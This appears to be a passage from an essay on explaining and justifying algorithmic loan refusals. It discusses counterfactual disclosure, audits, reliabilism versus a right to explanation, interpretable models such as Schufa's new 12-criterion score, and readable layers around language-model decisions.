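A better candidate is a duty to disclose every change to one item in her record that would by itself have reversed the decision. In the loan example there are two, and the lender would have to send both. It also couldn't leave out a change of sex on the ground that she can't act on it, so it would have had to tell the man in Finland that he would have got his loan as a woman. Even for a model with 130 yes/no features, the search would take very little computation. Where no single change is enough, the rule could require pairs. Some lists might be very long, and someone would then have to select from them again. Lenders would also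 object that complete lists reveal their models. But the correct list is well defined, which is usually not true of the explanations that attribution rules require.

Even if the law prescribes the explanation method, the lender can still choose the model. If two models predict repayment about equally well, the lender can adopt the one whose refusals are harder to contest.

Requiring lenders to disclose their settings is easier to introduce. Few applicants could use the fact that a lender chose a kernel width of 0.5, but consumer groups and lawyers could compare lenders and ask why one had chosen an unusual reference. The timing of the disclosure matters more than its detail. A lender that publishes its settings in advance and applies them to everyone can't adjust them for an applicant who looks likely to sue. The Dutch draft moves in this direction by asking companies to choose their explanation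 techniques while designing the system.

Giving auditors access to the model deals with the problem more directly, because an auditor doesn't have to trust the lender's account. If she can query the model freely, she can study its behaviour for herself, and she learns nothing new about it from the lender's explanations. But the applicant still needs a letter, and the auditor has to check that the letters are true and leave out nothing that matters. For this she needs both the letters and the model.

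She wouldn't have to read many of them to find a common fault. If 5% of a lender's refusal letters mislead people about what would change the decision, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the fault affects only one letter in a thousand, the chance falls to about 6%, so finding rare errors would still depend on individual complaints. Random checks would fit authorities' existing powers, since the GDPR entitles them to obtain all the information they need from a company. The checks also wouldn't require anyone to be as persistent as CK.

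An authority with the formula and the letters can establish that the lender's refusal depended on the loan applicant's low income and missed payment, and that the lender told her so. The authority would have to ask for the lender's repayment records to find out whether people like her fail to repay as often as a score of 0.80 implies.

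## Justification by track record or by an interpretable model

A lender with good repayment records might say it doesn't need to explain its model. If people with an applicant's score usually fail to repay, the score is a good reason to refuse her, however the model calculates it. Rudin would rather replace the black box with a model people can read, so that nobody has to explain it from the outside. If either approach worked, post-hoc explanations would matter much less for justifying decisions.

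### The case for a tested black box

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium they are still not sure why it stabilises mood. Plausible theories have sometimes been worse guides than results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes the case for opaque models in medicine as a consistency argument, which holds that if hospitals accept a drug on good evidence that it works, they should accept a model on the same kind of evidence.

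The philosophical version of this argument is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply it to computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. They borrow an example from Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso makes another good one likely only if the machine is reliable. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following the calculation. Oh calls such views externalist, because they don't require people to be able to state how the process works.

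Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Each has a counterpart in lending:

| Source | What the lender could check |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Does the software calculate what its designers intended, and do about 80% of people who score 0.80 fail to repay? |
| Robustness | Does a model of a different type also give the applicant a high score? |
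| Past successes and failures | How did the lender's earlier predictions turn out? |
| Expert knowledge | Do experienced loan officers find the score plausible? |

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own and verification and validation much stronger. Robustness may be less useful to a lender than to scientists comparing differently built epidemic simulations, because lending models trained on the same faulty payment records could all make the same mistake. Durán and Formanek also expect people to have reasons for trusting the checks themselves, and admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

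As a defence of the loan refusal, the argument needs four premises:

1. People with the applicant's score fail to repay about as often as the score implies.
2. The applicant is similar to the people on whom the lender tested the model.
3. A prediction from a reliable process is a good reason to act, even if nobody can follow the process.
4. Refusing people at this level of risk is a legitimate policy.

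Computational reliabilism supports (3). *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the conclusion cautiously, saying that reliability provides "defeasible" reasons to use an output in decisions, meaning reasons that further information can override.

For (4), the lender needs an argument about fairness. *Transparency As Design Publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2019) offers one based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of procedural justice. They argue that if an institution consistently uses a model that serves justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on unavoidably wrong predictions. Even if the score of 0.80 is accurate, 20 of every 100 people refused at that score would have repaid. On this argument, the lender treats all 100 justly as long as it can't tell which 20 would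 have repaid.

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that there are other ways to achieve these. For example, a regulator can compare a lender's approval rates for men and women without inspecting its model. Afroogh and colleagues similarly want experts to test and certify a system's performance instead of trying to explain its outputs afterwards.

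Testing can also expose faults that people would miss by reading a model. *Beyond transparency* (2025) discusses an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. The paper argues that someone who treats access to the algorithm's workings as justification would accept its verdicts, while a computational reliabilist would reject the algorithm as unreliable. Similarly, a lender could publish a simple formula that is useless for predicting who will repay.

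### Testing a refusal

In a randomised drug trial, researchers can compare patients who got the drug with patients who didn't, but a lender normally learns only whether the people it approved repaid. The loan model refuses everyone with a low income and a missed payment, so the lender gets no new repayment data about such people while it uses the model.

Suppose that only 40% of the applicants the model refuses would fail to repay, instead of the 70% or 80% it predicts. That is below the lender's cutoff, so the lender should approve them all. But if the model's other scores are right, it will still have a perfect record on the loans the lender makes. In the population used for the Shapley values, the model would be right about the 90% of applicants it approves and wrong about everyone it refuses.

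*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a related objection to computational reliabilism. Reliability can be assessed at different levels, and when a doctor and a model disagree, the doctor may be more reliable at one level and the model at another. Trusting whichever is more reliable may therefore not settle the disagreement. The lender's record also looks very different depending on whether the test covers all applicants or only those refused.

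A reliabilist can reply that the lender has no evidence of reliability for the people it refuses, and so hasn't justified refusing them. This is a good reply, but it means the lender has to get that evidence. It could look at loans it made before it adopted the model, if borrowers and economic conditions haven't changed much. Or it could lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 100 people who score 0.80 and the score was accurate, it could expect between about 72 and 88 of them to fail to repay, and a result in that range would rule out a true rate of 40%. But the test would be expensive, and would leave about 80 people with debts they couldn't pay.

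A prediction can also become unreliable when people start to act on it. The pneumonia model's prediction of low risk for asthma patients would have passed a test on the hospital's records, but it would have become false if the hospital had responded by cutting back the treatment that protected those patients. A reliabilist could say that the hospital had tested the model for one purpose and used it for another. Drug regulators approve drugs for particular uses, and hospitals could restrict models in the same way, after testing them against standard care.

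Even with equally good evidence, a loan refusal would be harder to justify than a prescription. A patient takes aspirin for her own benefit and can stop if it doesn't help. The lending model mainly protects the lender, and the applicant bears much of the harm from its mistakes.

### Reasons owed to the applicant

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs because of its results, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh uses cases like this to argue that people have a right to an explanation from powerful institutions they can't reasonably avoid. The right protects what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and contesting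 mistakes.

She thinks institutions owe people the rules and the main reasons for them. To help people plan, institutions should also say what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. People don't usually need to know what caused the particular decision about them. For example, an Australian algorithm wrongly flagged people as owing welfare money because it spread their annual income evenly over the year, although many had seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their case.

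Vredenburgh accepts that these rules may only approximate a complex algorithm. The lender could therefore write, "We refuse people who have both a low income and a missed payment in the past year, because about three-quarters of them fail to repay." A post-hoc method such as anchors could supply the rule, but the lender needs repayment data to support the reason. On this view, the lender owes the applicant both an explanation and the model's track record.

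People often need the reason as well as the rule to recognise a bad decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position wouldn't know they had grounds to complain, so she also wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates.

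Reliabilists can reply that there are easier ways to protect these interests. The lender could publish general advice about what helps people repay, let applicants see their data, and have a person review disputed decisions. Regulators and the public could argue about the rules without access to the model. *No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. Explanations may also make decisions less accurate. A lender that has to state its criteria in advance may have to ignore patterns that predict repayment well but are hard to describe, and then it will refuse more people who would have repaid.

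This reply is fairly convincing about planning but much less convincing about contesting mistakes. Suppose the lender tests 100 people who score 0.80, and exactly 80 fail to repay. In ten of the files, the missed payment is a clerical error. Four of those ten fail to repay, exactly as a score of 0.40 would predict, and so do 76 of the other 90. The score passes the test perfectly, but those ten people should have scored 0.40 and been approved.

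Loi and colleagues' argument doesn't justify refusing these ten people, because the lender could have avoided the mistakes by looking at their bank statements. If reliability provides only defeasible reasons, someone must be able to supply the information that overrides them. Here that is the applicant, who needs an explanation to know which entry to check, unless her file is short.

Explanation methods can have track records too. Oh suggests that evidence of reliability can justify post-hoc methods in science without complete access to a model's workings. A lender could similarly test the counterfactuals in its letters by querying the model about each one, then publish how many were true.

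### Models that people can read

Vredenburgh thinks the right to explanation can rule out an opaque procedure entirely when the stakes are high and people face harm or the loss of something they are entitled to. Rudin reaches a similar conclusion because she doubts that post-hoc explanations are faithful. Her proposal to use interpretable models instead depends on whether the task has one that is accurate enough and that people understand.

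Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and payment records. She argues that when such data is carefully prepared, complex models often perform no better than simple ones. One of her example models predicts that someone will be rearrested within two years if they are male and aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. She reports that this model is about as accurate as the far more complicated COMPAS.

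The comparison is good evidence that buying a complicated model doesn't guarantee better predictions. But it doesn't show that the three rules would match the best black box someone could build, and results for rearrest may not carry over to loans. Rudin's example also shows an advantage of readable rules. Anyone can see that the first rule uses sex and object to it, whereas the man in Finland learned only after an official investigation that his sex had counted against him.

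In the pneumonia case, a neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the readable models that researchers tried. But a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, which suggested that the network had learned it too. Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, argued for readable models in which people could find and correct such a rule.

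A post-hoc method could also have found the asthma rule, by changing only a patient's asthma status. But combinations of features are much harder to search, and someone reading the rules can notice a strange one without having to suspect it first. The asthma rule was easy to recognise as a problem because doctors know asthma is dangerous, but they might not have questioned a false rule that sounded plausible.

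A less accurate model can be worth using if people can correct more of its mistakes. Suppose a black box makes the right decision for 900 of 1,000 loan applicants and a readable model does so for 890. Faulty records cause 20 of each model's mistakes, and applicants who can read the rules get 12 of those corrected. The readable model then produces 902 right decisions, two more than an unexplained black box. But if the lender sent truthful counterfactuals that led to the same 12 corrections, the black box would produce 912. In this example, the case for the readable model depends on whether applicants can trust the lender's counterfactuals. They often have reason not to, since the lender can choose which true ones to send.

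People can understand a model and still use it badly. In some of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting an absurd estimate. People may also assume that changing a feature will change the outcome it predicts. Someone who learns that an old credit card improves her score may keep a card she doesn't need, although this won't make her any more likely to repay a loan.

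The lender could easily provide a readable model for the loan applicant. It could give one point for a low income and one for a missed payment, and refuse anyone with two points. Like the two-question tree, this scorecard matches all eight of the lender's decisions. The applicant could see that she has two points and would have one without the missed payment, and nobody would have to choose a kernel width or a reference population. The scorecard leaves out the exact scores, which the lender might want for setting interest rates, but the lender could keep those by publishing its one-line formula.

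Publishing the scorecard would establish what led to the refusal, but the lender would still have to justify the rule.

### Schufa's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026, Schufa introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves. The new score uses 12 criteria, while the method it replaced used about 250 data attributes, according to a law firm's client alert on Mondaq. Consumers earn points for each criterion, and the total ranges from 0 to 999, with higher scores indicating better creditworthiness. The criteria include a person's age, payment record and recent credit enquiries, and the number and age of their credit cards.

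The alert gives these points for the payment record:

| Payment record | Points |
|---|---|
| No payment problems | 264 |
| Problem settled two years ago | 152 |
| Problem settled one year ago | 135 |
| Problem just settled | 100 |
| Problem not settled | Schufa calculates no score |

Someone who has just settled a debt can work out that she will gain 35 points on this criterion over the next year and another 17 the year after. She couldn't learn this from Shapley shares of her current score. She can also see that after two years she will still be 112 points behind someone with a clean record, and ask Schufa to justify the difference.

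Schufa also now counts all credit enquiries made within 28 days as one, and an enquiry and the contract that follows it as a single event. Under the old method, someone who compared several offers could lose points each time. Consumers can now check their data and score for free, and businesses see the same score. The general score that Schufa had given consumers since 2008 differed from the industry-specific scores that lenders used, so studying it was of limited help.

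A readable score is particularly valuable from a bureau as influential as Schufa, which holds data on more than 68 million people. Vredenburgh argues that personal explanations matter less where banks have to use several different scoring models. But someone with a low Schufa score may have trouble finding a lender, landlord or phone company that doesn't use it.

The alert doesn't report how the change affected accuracy. Dropping most of the attributes may have reduced it only slightly if they largely repeated one another, but some may have helped to predict unusual cases. Schufa could test this by calculating both scores for the same people and comparing the predictions with their later repayments. This is easier because Schufa still supplies older scores alongside the new one. The results would be less informative about people whom lenders refused, since nobody would know whether they would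 have repaid.

The list of criteria also makes a possible legal problem easy to see. It includes the consumer's age, which Germany's new section 37a will reportedly bar from the scoring it regulates. Lawyers would have to determine whether the ban covers this use of age, but they don't need to query a model to find out that age matters. The list still doesn't show how each bank uses the score.

### Decisions that depend on language

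Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but they write that language models "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations" and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding how these models behave.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that in many fields the choice between a black box and a readable model has disappeared because language models have become part of the infrastructure. He proposes putting a readable model between the language model and the decision. This would be a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts depend on one another, with probabilities attached. For a benefits claim, experts would first decide which facts to include, such as income, residence and employment status. A language model would read the claimant's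 documents and propose a value for each fact. The network would check whether these values fit together, send any conflict back to the language model, and calculate the result. A language model would then put the result into words.

A lender could do something similar by having a language model read an applicant's bank statements and fill in the three features of the loan formula. If the model mistook an on-time payment for a missed one, the applicant could see the wrong entry and dispute it without needing to know why the model had misread the statement. Leonelli acknowledges that turning language into the network's fixed categories is the most technically uncertain part of his proposal.

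The lender in this example doesn't need a language model. If it used one anyway, it couldn't defend the opaque result by saying that language models have no readable equivalent, because a readable lending model would do the same job. That defence is more plausible when the decision depends on judging a text as a whole, such as whether an essay makes a good argument, because a short list of facts might leave out what makes the essay good. An institution that can't find a readable model for such a task has to rely on performance tests and explanations from the outside, or leave the decision to people.
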